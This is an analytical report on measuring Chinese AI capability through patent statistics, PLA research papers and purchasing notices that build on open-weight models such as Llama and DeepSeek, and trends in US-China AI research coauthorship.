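They also count by the office that granted the patent. Canon, Samsung and Sony are among the largest owners of the AI patents they count as "US", and Microsoft, IBM and Google are among the ten largest owners of Chinese patents on language processing. WIPO instead counts by where the inventors are, which is better for estimating how much inventing a country does.

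#### Foreign filings

Filing abroad costs more, and a second office has to examine the invention, so analysts often treat foreign filings as a sign of quality. China IPR's *Using and Misusing Chinese Patent Data* (2026) reports that Chinese applicants in all fields filed 49,740 invention applications in the United States in 2023. That was about 3% of the number they filed at home. American applicants filed 40,380 in China, so the Chinese lead on this measure was small.

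Applicants had published only about 9% of 2025 generative AI patent families, or 3,297 worldwide, in two or more jurisdictions. Even if all 3,297 had come from China, fewer than one in six Chinese families would have been international. The share may rise, because applicants often file at home first and abroad later.

The rate of foreign filing is an imperfect guide to the quality of inventions. State Grid runs a Chinese electricity network, so it has little reason to pay for an American patent on even a good method of maintaining it. A high rate can also include improper applications. By 2025 the US patent office had identified over 3,900 applications affected by falsified signatures and similar irregularities, though these were a small fraction of Chinese filings.

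#### Forward citations

A forward citation is a later patent's reference to an earlier one. American patents received 51.9% of the forward citations to AI patents granted from 2010 to 2024, and Chinese patents received 29.8%. Stanford HAI contrasts the American figure with America's 12.1% share of patents, but that share is for 2024 alone. In 2015 the American share was 42.8%, and older patents have had longer to collect citations.

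A comparison over the same years is fairer. Fang and colleagues found that the American and Chinese patent offices each granted about 650,000 AI patents from 2010 to 2023. If the numbers were also about equal in Stanford HAI's data, the average American patent received around 1.7 times as many citations as the average Chinese one.

About 44% of Chinese AI patents remain uncited after ten years, compared with 19% of American ones. The Chinese figure is not unusual, since South Korea's is 42%.

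Total citation counts can hide differences in foreign interest because they include domestic citations. *AI Supremacy*, a thesis from the University of Gothenburg, analysed 915,891 AI patents. Patents from Chinese universities received about as many citations in total as those from American corporations, but 45% fewer from abroad. Chinese firms' patents received 25% fewer from abroad. Part of the gap may come from the method, because China produces most of the world's new AI patents, and their citations count as foreign when they go to American or Korean patents but not when they go to Chinese ones.

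| Measure | China | United States | China's figure as a multiple of America's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI inventions, 2014–2023 (The Star) | 38,200 | 6,300 | 6.1 |
| AI patents granted in 2024 (Stanford HAI) | 97,990 | 15,920 | 6.2 |
| AI patents granted by each country's office in 2023 (Fang and colleagues) | 183,302 | 48,197 | 3.8 |
| Invention applications filed in the other country in 2023, all fields (China IPR) | 49,740 | 40,380 | 1.2 |
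| Share of forward citations to AI patents granted 2010–2024 (Stanford HAI) | 29.8% | 51.9% | 0.6 |

### Subsidies and quotas

For many years, Chinese governments at various levels paid people to file patents. If a city pays 5,000 yuan for each application and an application costs 3,000, a company makes 2,000 yuan on every one it files, even if the invention is worthless. Governments also included patent targets in their plans and in their evaluations of institutions. At universities, patents could count towards promotion, funding or a degree. China IPR notes that these incentives mostly affected domestic filings, which is another reason to look at foreign ones.

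In January 2021, China's patent office told local governments to stop subsidising applications by that June and to phase out their remaining patent subsidies by 2025. A subsidised application from early 2021 could become a grant in 2023 or later, so an analyst who wants to see the effect of the change should sort patents by filing date.

The recent surge in generative AI patents is harder to attribute to these payments, because most of the Chinese patent families published in 2024 and 2025 would have been filed after the application subsidies were due to end. Targets and university rules could still have encouraged some of these filings.

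### Are the patents worth anything?

Fang and colleagues tested whether investors value Chinese AI patents by measuring how far listed companies' share prices moved around the time of a grant, after allowing for market-wide movements. AI patents were worth more on average than other patents in both China and the United States, which would be surprising if Chinese companies had filed them only to collect subsidies. The average Chinese patent was worth less than the average American one.

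The method converts a change in share price into money, so the same percentage change is worth more at a larger company. Some of the premium may therefore exist because large companies file more AI patents. The method also can't value a university's patents, because universities have no shares. *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a brief from the Stanford research center SCCEI, is therefore wrong to include universities' patents in the stock-market premium.

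#### Do private firms use state patents?

The evidence on universities and state-owned firms comes from citations. Fang and colleagues scored how readily private Chinese firms cite AI patents from each of three groups, after adjusting for how many patents each group has. The scores add up to 1, so each group would score about 0.33 if the firms had no preference.

| Whose AI patents private Chinese firms cite | Score |
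|---|---|
| Other private firms | 0.467 |
| State-owned firms | 0.321 |
| Universities and research institutes | 0.212 |

Private firms cite one another's patents about one and a half times as readily as those of state-owned firms, and over twice as readily as those of universities and institutes. American companies, by contrast, cite patents from universities and institutes about 90% as readily as they cite company patents. Fang and colleagues add the scores for state-owned firms and for universities and institutes to get 0.533, and conclude that private firms are more likely to build on state-sector inventions than on one another's, a claim Stanford SCCEI repeats. But 0.533 is low, because any two of the three groups would together score 0.67 if firms had no preference.

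The scores are still evidence that state patents are not junk. Private firms cite state-owned firms' patents at close to the neutral rate, and they would have no obvious reason to do so if the patents were useless.

#### Reliance on American inventions

To measure China's reliance on American knowledge, Fang and colleagues compare how often Chinese patents cite American and Chinese ones, adjusting for how many of each exist:

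reliance = (citations to US patents ÷ number of US patents) ÷ (citations to Chinese patents ÷ number of Chinese patents)

Suppose Chinese patents make 300 citations to a stock of 1,000 American patents and 600 to a stock of 3,000 Chinese ones. That is 0.3 citations per American patent and 0.2 per Chinese patent, a ratio of 1.5. The average American patent is therefore more useful to Chinese inventors than the average Chinese one, even though most of the citations go to Chinese patents.

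On this measure, Chinese patents rely on American patents more in AI than in other fields, while American patents rely on Chinese patents less in AI than in other fields. Reliance has generally grown in both directions since 2005, which is evidence against a technological separation, at least up to 2023.

Stanford HAI seems to find the opposite, that American filings cite Chinese patents often and Chinese filings cite American ones much less. The two may be measuring different things. American applicants have to disclose the relevant earlier work they know of, so American patents tend to have long reference lists, which raises simple citation counts. Fang and colleagues' measure is the better guide to reliance because it divides foreign citations by domestic ones, so the length of the lists matters less.

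### Eighteen months late

Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after filing. Applicants in China can ask for earlier publication, and applicants in the United States who don't file abroad can keep an application unpublished until the patent is granted.

AI can change a great deal in 18 months. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic said that the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, had been doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, 18 months is 4.5 doublings:

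2^(18 ÷ 4) = 2^4.5 ≈ 23

If a laboratory made an invention when its models could handle one-hour tasks, the best models would be able to handle tasks of about 23 hours by the time the invention became public. That 23-fold increase depends heavily on the doubling time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR, a research group that measures task lengths, found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, which would make the increase about sixfold.

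The delay was obvious after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. In 2023, WIPO still counted only 881 new patent families on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, compared with 2,370 on generative adversarial networks, an older method used mostly for images. An analyst relying on patents would have thought the older method was ahead. By 2025 there were over 14,100 families on language models and 5,245 on the older networks.

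### Trade secrets and secret patents

A company can keep an invention secret instead of patenting it. WIPO thinks OpenAI relies mainly on trade secrets and speed, since its few patents cover product features such as text editing and image generation rather than the basic design of its models.

Secrecy makes particular sense for training methods. A patent would explain the method to every competitor, but the owner would struggle to prove that a rival was using it inside a private data center. The method might also be out of date before the patent office granted the patent. Secrecy makes less sense for a product feature, because competitors can see it anyway and the owner can see if they copy it. Even when secrecy makes sense, an employee can take a trade secret to another company, and the law gives no protection against a rival who discovers it independently.

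Governments can also keep patents secret. In the United States, the patent office can order an applicant not to disclose an invention if publication would harm national security, and it withholds the patent while the order lasts. In the 1930s the physicist Leo Szilard assigned a patent on the nuclear chain reaction to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In China, a special office examines defence patents and keeps them out of the ordinary database. Chinese law also requires a security review before anyone applies abroad to patent an invention made in China.

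An outsider can't treat the absence of patents on military AI as evidence that the work isn't happening, because the most sensitive inventions and the best training methods are the ones most likely to be missing from patent records.

### What patents can still show

Patents are most useful for finding where organisations apply AI. State Grid published 853 of its 1,144 generative AI families in 2024 and 2025, and WIPO links this growth to uses such as managing the electricity network and predicting when equipment will fail. Chinese patents on computer vision rose sharply from 2022. Fang and colleagues suggest industrial demand and government support as reasons, and mention surveillance, self-driving vehicles and factories. Denmark's AI patents are concentrated in energy and wind power, as one would expect from its industries.

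Hardware patents are also worth reading, because competitors can buy a chip and take it apart, which makes its design harder to keep secret. The largest Chinese owners of AI hardware patents include Baidu and Tencent, but also Zhejiang University, Xidian University and the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China. An analyst following China's efforts to replace foreign chips could start with the inventors named on their patents.

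The names on a patent can reveal links that organisations don't advertise. Two applicants on one patent suggest a joint project, and an inventor who appears first for a university and later for a company has probably changed jobs. If a professor stops publishing papers and her name then appears on Huawei's patent applications, work for Huawei probably explains the silence, though the applications may not become public until 18 months after filing.

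## Military papers that use open-weight language models

The most sensitive military inventions stay out of patent databases, but PLA researchers still publish papers on AI. Since 2023, some of these researchers have named the language models they build on, many of which are open-weight models from civilian developers, including Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Such papers are good evidence of what interests PLA researchers. Analysts have turned to the PLA's purchasing notices to find out whether the armed forces use the results.

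### Recognising a military paper

An analyst decides whether a paper is military by checking the authors' institutes, where those institutes sit in the military system, who funded the work and which journal published it. These clues can conflict, as they do for the best-known paper of this kind. *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presented ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions. Two of the six authors worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's leading research body, and the journal belongs to the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. But the funder was the Beijing Natural Science Foundation, a city fund, and the other four authors were at universities. An analyst who sorted papers by funder or by the first author's employer would have classified it as civilian.

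University affiliations are also hard to classify as civilian or military. Three of the authors, including the first, were at the Beijing Institute of Technology. Haver (2025), in *Artificial Eyes*, a study for the security company Recorded Future, counts it as a civilian university, but it is also one of the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities with a long record of defence research. A Reuters review of two years of patent filings, printed in Taipei Times (2025), grouped the Seven Sons with the National University of Defense Technology. It found 35 applications that mentioned Nvidia's A100 chip, but readers can't tell how many came from military personnel.

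Lists of known defence universities also miss some suppliers. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) examined 338 organisations that had each won at least two AI-related contracts from the PLA. Nearly three quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. Some were universities without well-documented defence ties that had won contracts for products with clear military uses. An analyst who added these universities to the list would then count everything else they publish as military research.

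### ChatBIT

Zhang and colleagues wanted a model that could help PLA analysts work with public sources. They said existing language models produced too many false statements to be used directly. They collected about 100,000 dialogue records online and used them to fine-tune LLaMA-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, specialised set of data.

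Pomfret and Pang (2024) brought the ChatBIT paper to a wide audience on 1 November 2024 with their Reuters report, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. They gave the base model as "Llama 2 13B" and its release date as February 2023. The base was almost certainly the first LLaMA, which Meta released that February, because the paper's abstract names LLaMA-13B and Llama 2 did not come out until July. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, also linked ChatBIT to Llama 2, and RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025) repeated the error in July 2025. The researchers' base model was 16 months old when the paper came out, and the mistake makes them look a generation more up to date than they were.

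#### What the tests measured

Zhang and colleagues compared ChatBIT with one other model, Vicuna-13B, which also started from LLaMA-13B. ChatBIT scored 2.4 points higher on a measure called BLEU and between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher on three versions of another, ROUGE. Both measures compare the wording of a model's answer with that of a reference answer. If the reference is "The laboratory is in Maryland" and the model answers "The laboratory is in Virginia", the simplest version of ROUGE gives 80% because four of the five words match, although the answer is wrong.

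The ChatBIT paper concluded that the model gave more accurate and reliable information. A model trained on thousands of military dialogues will tend to phrase its answers like them, so it could gain a few points without having learned many more facts. Cheung describes two sample questions on which ChatBIT did better, one about the US Army Research Laboratory and one about a way of rating weapons, but the developers chose both examples, so they add little evidence.

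ChatBIT soon became associated with a much more impressive number. Vicuna's developers had claimed that their model achieved about 90% of ChatGPT's quality, with GPT-4 as the judge. Cheung reported this as 90% of GPT-4's performance, and Pomfret and Pang wrote that ChatBIT had beaten models "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta's open-source Llama model* then attributed the 90% to ChatBIT itself. Zhang and colleagues report no comparison with GPT-4 in their abstract.

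#### Meta's reply

Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Its terms forbid military use, but it can do little to enforce them once people have downloaded a model. Within days, Meta was promoting Llama for American national security (Fortune, 2024).

Joelle Pineau, a Meta vice president, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens, or fragments of text, that most models train on. The comparison is a bit unfair, because ChatBIT's base model had already trained on about a trillion tokens and fine-tuning normally needs far less data. She had better reason to ask what the researchers had achieved. They didn't say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service, and Reuters could not confirm its capabilities or its computing power. The researchers mentioned strategic planning and command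 decisions only as uses to explore in future.

The work seems to have continued. One of the two military authors was Geng Guotong, of the academy's Military Science Information Research Center. In December 2024 the center applied for a patent on fine-tuning a language model to write Chinese news briefs from English websites. Geng is the first inventor on the application, which Haver lists. The application mentions Llama and several Chinese models, including Qwen. It is better evidence of a continuing project than anything in the ChatBIT paper, but it doesn't show that anyone reads the briefs.

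### DeepSeek and the purchasing notices

Other military projects besides ChatBIT used Llama. Cheung found that researchers at AVIC, the state aircraft maker, had used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar, and that this raised their scores in a simulation by 25 to 31%. Researchers at the arms maker Norinco were exploring Llama 2 for simulated troops in war games.

In early 2025 attention moved to DeepSeek, which had released its V3 model in December and R1 in January. Haver found the first PLA and defence-industry purchasing documents to mention it in February. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reported in October that dozens of PLA documents had called for DeepSeek-based tools within six months. Two CSET studies added many more notices. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined requests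 for bids from 2023 and 2024. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, extended the search into 2026.

| Study | What the researchers searched | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Haver | PLA and defence-industry purchasing records, mostly late 2023 to May 2025, plus papers and patents | Over 150 references to DeepSeek, some to the same documents |
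| Taipei Times | Hundreds of papers, patents and purchasing records | A dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Qwen |
| Jamestown Foundation | Several hundred PLA tenders from six months of 2025 | Dozens of documents asking for DeepSeek-based tools |
| Probasco and colleagues | Over 9,000 AI-related PLA requests, 2023–2024 | Many kinds of AI, with no count by type |
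| McFaul and colleagues | 2,857 AI-related PLA contract awards, 2023–2024 | 1,560 winning organisations |
| McFaul and Bresnick | Thousands of AI-related PLA documents from three years | Requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek, with no totals |

The figures for DeepSeek differ partly because Haver counted references, including repeats, and included defence companies, while Reuters counted only PLA tenders that its reporters had seen. All the figures are a very small share of the notices the PLA publishes. Its purchasing website posts about 25,000 a day, or some 4.5 million in six months, so a few dozen about DeepSeek are roughly one in 100,000.

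CSET's totals cover much more than language models because Probasco and colleagues counted requests for anything that supports AI or autonomous systems, including virtual reality and smart manufacturing. They used keywords and a language model to find AI-related requests, translated them with a language model, and read a large subset themselves. The requests end in December 2024, just before the DeepSeek boom. The Chinese term for "large model" is also broad and can refer to systems that don't generate text, so Haver counted a mention only if something else in the document confirmed that it meant generative AI.

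Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Probasco and colleagues say the requests they studied are no longer online, and they leave out citations because the documents are sensitive. Reuters could not verify all of Jamestown's tenders.

The requests can be very specific. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber training range that worked with DeepSeek and offered "intelligent attack". That August another unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate, answer questions, analyse flight paths and compare images. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which the United States doesn't allow companies to export to China, to run "DeepSeek-70B" and Alibaba's Qwen-32B. DeepSeek's best-known 70B model is a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek retrained on R1's outputs, so the laboratory may have been asking to run a modified American model.

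### From a proposal to a system in use

A military system usually passes through several steps before a unit relies on it. Someone proposes a use, researchers build and test a prototype, a unit asks for bids, a supplier wins the contract, and soldiers use the result. Evidence from later steps points more strongly to adoption.

| Step | Reported cases | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Someone proposes a use | Beihang University's patent filing on using DeepSeek against drones; the news-brief patent | A working system |
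| Researchers test a prototype | ChatBIT; AVIC's radar jamming; Xi'an Technological University's battle planner | An independent test, or a buyer |
| A unit asks for bids | The Anhui cyber range; the 16 H100 chips | A supplier and a delivery |
| A supplier wins the contract | A disease-warning system; DeepSeek tools from private companies | Evidence that the product works and that people use it |
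| A unit uses the system | The supplier TRS's claim to have military customers | Confirmation from anyone but the seller |

Proposals are common and take little effort to write. *Intelligence Enhancement and Intelligence Limitations for Class ChatGPT-Like Empowered Command and Control*, which Haver attributes to researchers at Geng's center, discusses how ChatGPT-like models might help commanders and warns that their limitations could be catastrophic. A proposal can also be old by the time it is published. Jin and Bao (2026), in *Preliminary exploration of test data analysis technology for intelligent system*, proposed using language models to analyse tests of military AI. The journal received the paper in January 2024 and published it in May 2026, so the idea dates from a year before R1.

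Claims about prototypes also need checking. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would have needed 48 hours. That would give the humans about 17 seconds per scenario, which is not how planners work. The comparison is also little evidence of the quality of the system's assessments. Norinco went further than most researchers when it unveiled a DeepSeek-powered vehicle, the P60, in February 2025, but the launch doesn't show that the army has bought it.

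Outsiders can trace the disease-warning system further than any other language-model case. In November 2024 a body that was probably part of the PLA asked for a generative AI system to spot early signs of outbreaks in online data. Haver found bidding results from December that ranked Zhongke Wenge, a Beijing company, first. Probasco and colleagues quote nearly the same wording from a request in their own collection, so an analyst who combined the two studies would probably count this tender twice.

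There is very little evidence at the top of the scale. TRS, a software company, suggested in its annual report that the buyers of its intelligence model included the PLA's National Defense University, but Haver warns that sellers have a reason to exaggerate. A senior designer at an AVIC aircraft institute said more directly that his team was using DeepSeek, but they are engineers at a state company, so his statement doesn't show what any military unit is doing. *Subject identification of open-source information for defense science and technology frontiers* reports that its software, which uses a much smaller language model to sort defence topics, has already had some success in practice. The abstract of the ChatBIT paper makes no such claim.

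### Adoption, or a cheap way to publish?

One reading of these papers is that the PLA is adopting language models and its researchers are writing up the work. Cheung told Reuters that the ChatBIT paper was the first substantial evidence of PLA experts systematically trying to use open models for military purposes. PLA researchers have also moved from general enthusiasm to practical complaints, which people tend to make when they are seriously considering a tool. The Jamestown Foundation cites researchers at an army artillery academy who thought R1 too large for small vehicles and found that V3 sometimes assigned targets too aggressively.

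The other reading is that academics need publications, and a free model is the cheapest way to get one. ChatBIT fits this reading well. Making it took a download, some text from the internet and a modest amount of computing, and its makers compared it only with a closely related model. *A Method for Named Entity Recognition in Military Intelligence Domain* even presents low cost as an advantage in its abstract, because a small general model could learn to pick out names in specialised text with little extra training. Military researchers will also use models that no army could depend on. In June 2024 the Academy of Military Sciences' War Research Institute applied for a patent that involved OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which runs on an American company's servers.

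A paper like ChatBIT is weak evidence that PLA units are starting to use language models routinely, because academics would often write one anyway. Suppose there is a 20% chance that units are doing so, and that such a paper is 90% likely to appear if they are and 60% likely if they aren't. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the paper raises the chance to only 27%. A run of contracts that is 50% likely if units are adopting the models and 5% likely if they aren't has a ratio of 10, and would raise the chance to 71%. These numbers are invented, but the difference between the ratios is realistic, because a unit gets no publication out of issuing a tender.

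The papers of 2024 look mostly like low-cost research, while the tenders of 2025 are evidence that the PLA has started buying, apparently in small amounts. The 2,090 contracts with known values in McFaul and colleagues' data averaged about $256,000, and these cover all kinds of AI. Probasco and colleagues found that most requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which they take as a sign of experiments. They say the requests don't show whether the PLA adopted anything.

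McFaul and Bresnick go further, writing that the PLA "is deploying" leading Chinese models. Their examples are requests, which can't prove that the models are in use. They were also arguing for tighter controls on chip exports, just before a congressional committee was due to discuss them. But the public notices leave out classified purchases, so the PLA could be using the models more than any of these studies can show.

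### Dependence on civilian models

The military researchers in these cases mostly build on models that others developed. A Norinco institute's patent describes a "military" language model that could help with every stage of intelligence work, but that model is based on ChatGLM, from Zhipu and Tsinghua University. The company DataExa advertises what it calls China's first military large model, and Haver found that the company's intelligence chatbot also ran on ChatGLM. McFaul and Bresnick know of no government effort that matches the leading commercial labs.

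An outsider can learn something about the PLA's tools by testing civilian models such as Qwen-32B. The PLA's version might be better at some tasks, because the PLA can train it on material outsiders don't have. The Norinco patent, for example, proposes using intercepted signals and reports from human sources. Fine-tuning on such data could teach a model a lot about foreign weapons but is unlikely to turn a mediocre model into one of the world's best.

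The dependence extends to hardware. Reuters found 35 patent applications that mentioned Nvidia's A100 and 15 from the same institutions that mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. The documents don't give dates, so some of the Nvidia chips may have reached China before the United States banned their export in 2022. Contractors increasingly advertise Chinese chips, and many of the tenders in CSET's collection require domestic technology.

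If Chinese companies stopped releasing their weights, foreign analysts could no longer test the models that the PLA builds on. The PLA would probably be affected much less, because it could buy the models privately or ask for them. Its dependence on civilian labs is also modest evidence that the military has no secret model of similar quality, since a unit with access to something better would have little reason to ask for DeepSeek. But the units that publish tenders are ordinary ones, and a secret project might not share its model with them.

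## Joint papers by American and Chinese researchers

An American who works with a Chinese laboratory can learn things that papers and purchasing notices may leave out, such as what its researchers tried without success and what they plan to do next. Fewer Americans now seem to work with Chinese laboratories. One large study found that American and Chinese collaboration on AI peaked in 2019, though how far it has fallen since depends on the measure.

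### How to measure coauthorship

The simplest measure is the number of papers with at least one author at an institution in each country. An analyst can also divide that number by China's total output or by America's. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute allows for the output of both countries at once. ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* calls its measure collaboration intensity:

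intensity = joint papers ÷ √(China's papers × America's papers)

ASPI also gives a joint paper less weight if authors from other countries took part, an adjustment left out of the example below. Suppose American and Chinese researchers each write 1,000 AI papers in a year, including 100 they write together. Some years later, China's total has risen to 3,000, America's is still 1,000, and joint papers have risen to 150.

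| Measure | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Number of joint papers | 100 | 150 |
| Joint papers as a share of America's | 10% | 15% |
| Joint papers as a share of China's | 10% | 5% |
| Collaboration intensity | 0.10 | 0.087 |

American researchers are working with China more than before, but the share of China's papers that have American co-authors has halved, entirely because China publishes more papers. An analyst who looked only at that share would wrongly report a fall in collaboration. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) warns against reading this kind of decline as a response to security policy.

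A joint paper also needn't involve an American. *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022) cites research which found that a significant share of China's recorded coauthorship with other countries came from Chinese nationals abroad working with someone in China. A researcher with posts in both countries can produce a "joint" paper alone. The number of people with such double posts fell sharply in 2021, according to research cited in *A half-century of global collaboration in science and the 'Shrinking World'* (2022). If some of them only stopped listing one employer, the count of joint papers fell even though they kept the same contacts.

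### The trend in AI

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.4 million AI papers published from 2000 to 2025 and recorded in Web of Science. They divide the period into four phases:

- **2000–2009:** Western countries dominated the network of collaboration.
- **2010–2016:** China rose to become a second center.
- **2017–2021:** Collaboration reached its peak, despite growing political strain.
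- **2022–2025:** The network split, in what they call "strategic bifurcation".

China now publishes the most, but Zhang and colleagues find that the United States still has more influence over the structure of the network. Marina Zhang told Rachel Cheung of The Wire China that the two countries' partnership in AI peaked in 2019 (*The AI Science Separation*, 2026). The decline therefore started during the third phase, about three years before the date Zhang and colleagues give for the split.

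Other data suggest a less sharp turn. ETO found that the number of joint American and Chinese AI papers rose by about 3% from 2020 to 2021, while Japanese government analysts found a 5% fall in joint papers across all fields in 2021. ETO cautions that the two datasets may not match. Even in ETO's figures, joint work grew more slowly than before, while AI research as a whole grew rapidly. According to Ellis, China was still America's top collaborator on AI in Digital Science's data, which run to 2024.

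The United States and China have so many researchers that they would write many papers together even if they were somewhat reluctant to collaborate. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) tries to account for the effect of size, using nearly 2 million AI papers from OpenAlex. In 2021, for example, French researchers wrote 198 papers with Italians and only 52 with Tunisians, but the joint papers made up 5% of Italy's collaborations and 15% of Tunisia's. For each pair of countries, the study compares the actual number of joint papers with the number expected if countries chose their partners at random, given how much each collaborated abroad.

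Joint papers by American and Chinese researchers had increased since the 2000s, but by less than expected under this test, and the shortfall grew. The calculation excludes purely Chinese papers, so their growth can't produce the shortfall by arithmetic alone. The shortfall also began long before the American security measures that people usually blame for the decline in collaboration.

### What caused the decline

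The China Initiative, a US Justice Department program that ran from 2018 to 2022, is usually blamed for the downturn in joint papers. Its stated purpose was to counter economic espionage, but ASPI says that at first it mainly prosecuted academics who had failed to disclose Chinese ties in grant applications. ASPI attributes the downturn to American policy because the two coincided. The timing doesn't match exactly, since a project that researchers decided against in 2019 would have produced its papers in 2020 or later.

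Accounts from scientists are better evidence that the program frightened people. Ren Mengye of New York University told The Wire China that researchers worry about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. A computer scientist at an American public university said he was careful in his dealings with Chinese colleagues, although his research is public. Such fear could outlast the program, and collaboration didn't recover after 2022.

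Restrictions on visas and movement probably matter more now than they did in 2019. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. If both figures are right, the number was about 55% of its 2017 level a year earlier, so about half of the drop happened in the last year, too recently to have affected most of these papers.

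Funding rules have had surprisingly little visible effect on British research collaboration with China. The UK's national research funder spent £112 million on joint projects with China in 2016 and only £400,000 in 2022, but in ASPI's data collaboration levelled off without clearly falling. Either papers from old grants were still coming out, or most joint papers never depended on those grants.

The pandemic kept people from visiting one another, and China's borders stayed largely closed until January 2023. But the Japanese analysts found that international papers in general rose by 7% in 2021, while joint American and Chinese papers fell. Chinese rules on sending data abroad, which CNKI gave as its reason for cutting off foreign readers, took effect in September 2022. They may have discouraged projects that need Chinese data, but they came too late to cause a peak in 2019.

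The growth of Chinese research explains much of the fall in *shares*. *The Securitization of Science* found that the share of China's papers with foreign coauthors fell between 2018 and 2022 in all 20 fields it could analyse. The drop was 2.7 percentage points in engineering and 17.3 in psychology. If security rules were the main cause, the share should have fallen further in engineering than in psychology, unless engineering started with fewer foreign coauthors. China also needs foreign partners less than it once did. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that more elite AI researchers now work in China than in the United States.

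But growth at home can't easily explain why China's foreign collaboration has shifted away from America. In ASPI's data, which cover 74 technologies, Americans took part in nearly half of China's international papers in 2016 but slightly more than a quarter recently. Chinese researchers kept collaborating abroad, increasingly with Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The most likely reasons for the shift are American policy and the fear it caused, along with a drift that had already begun.

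### The NeurIPS dispute

US sanctions nearly kept some Chinese institutions out of a leading AI conference in 2026. On 23 March, the California foundation that runs the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) published a handbook saying it couldn't accept papers from institutions under US sanctions. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, in *AI頂級會議拒受制裁機構論文 中國多家學會抗議*, relayed a report that NeurIPS had never before applied such a test at submission. It had usually dealt with these cases one by one, after accepting a paper. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities* noted that the rule shut out the electronics company Huawei, a former sponsor of the conference.

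The organisers reversed the rule after four days. They said they had meant to apply only a list aimed at drug traffickers and terrorists, and that a misunderstanding with their lawyers had led them to link to a much broader database. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* that even the narrower list, which the original text named, includes 873 Chinese entities.

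By then Chinese professional bodies had called for a boycott. The China Computer Federation later accepted the organisers' explanation, according to Dagens' *China boycotts US AI conference*. The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) did not relent. It stopped paying for scientists to attend and refused to count papers from the 2026 conference when evaluating researchers. A Chinese scientist who had helped run earlier conferences told The Wire China that many of his peers had decided not to submit, for fear of seeming "politically incorrect".

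China had overtaken the United States in papers at the previous NeurIPS. If its paper count falls in 2026, an analyst should suspect the boycott before concluding that Chinese research has weakened or become secret.

### What coauthors and visitors learn

A paper usually describes the experiment that worked. The coauthors know how many failed, and perhaps why. They may know whether the group waited a week for eight chips or had hundreds to spare, who has just left for a company, and which project the head of the laboratory asks about first. A visitor can learn some of this over lunch, but hosts can choose what visitors see, and a coauthor may know only one project well.

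Cheung's interviews contain two examples of information that would not appear in a research paper. A scientist who helps organise a Chinese AI conference said that CAST and other national bodies had approached the organisers of such events about making them more competitive. The American computer scientist said that his university now struggled to find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. An analyst could learn something about official priorities from the first and about where good students are going from the second.

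Governments have no reliable way of hearing what scientists learn from foreign colleagues. A scientist might mention it to an official at a funding agency, or serve on an advisory panel like those that assessed Soviet science. Often nobody asks, or the scientist doesn't realise that a detail about computers would interest anyone. Speaking up also carries a risk, because an American who tells an official about a Chinese colleague's large new cluster also reveals that he has a Chinese colleague. If governments asked visiting scientists to report on their hosts, China would have good reason to stop inviting them.

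### Does less coauthorship mean less visibility?

The loss is probably small for the best Chinese models, because the companies that build them had few American coauthors. The Decoder, summarising a study by the Hoover Institution and Stanford HAI, describes DeepSeek's research team as almost entirely based in China. Academic partners may also be losing contact with companies in general. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examined 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences and found that collaboration with industry was shrinking in machine learning, whichever country the authors came from.

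Published Chinese work has become easier for foreigners to find even as joint work has declined. The Association for Computing Machinery, which publishes in English, put out about 40,000 articles in 2025. About 40% had a corresponding author in China, double the figure for 2020, and Americans can read all of these without having contacts there.

The damage is greater for university research, because coauthors can tell analysts things that aren't in a paper, such as whether a result was hard to get, or whether a professor who has stopped publishing is ill, busy or working for Huawei. American analysts might get some of this knowledge from allies. Gallo and colleagues found that France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel had grown closer to both China and the United States, while Britain and Germany had moved towards the United States and away from China. But governments don't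 always consult their own scientists, and here they would have to consult those of other countries.

### Did collaboration give away more than it revealed?

Supporters of restrictions argue that China learned more from joint research than America did. Chinese researchers who return home after working in the United States take their training with them, which Zegart and Johnston call "a key mechanism for strategic knowledge transfer" in their study of DeepSeek. Some joint work has also helped the Chinese military. In 2018 ASPI reported that Australian universities were collaborating with the Chinese military, often through universities that looked civilian and sometimes with Australian government grants.

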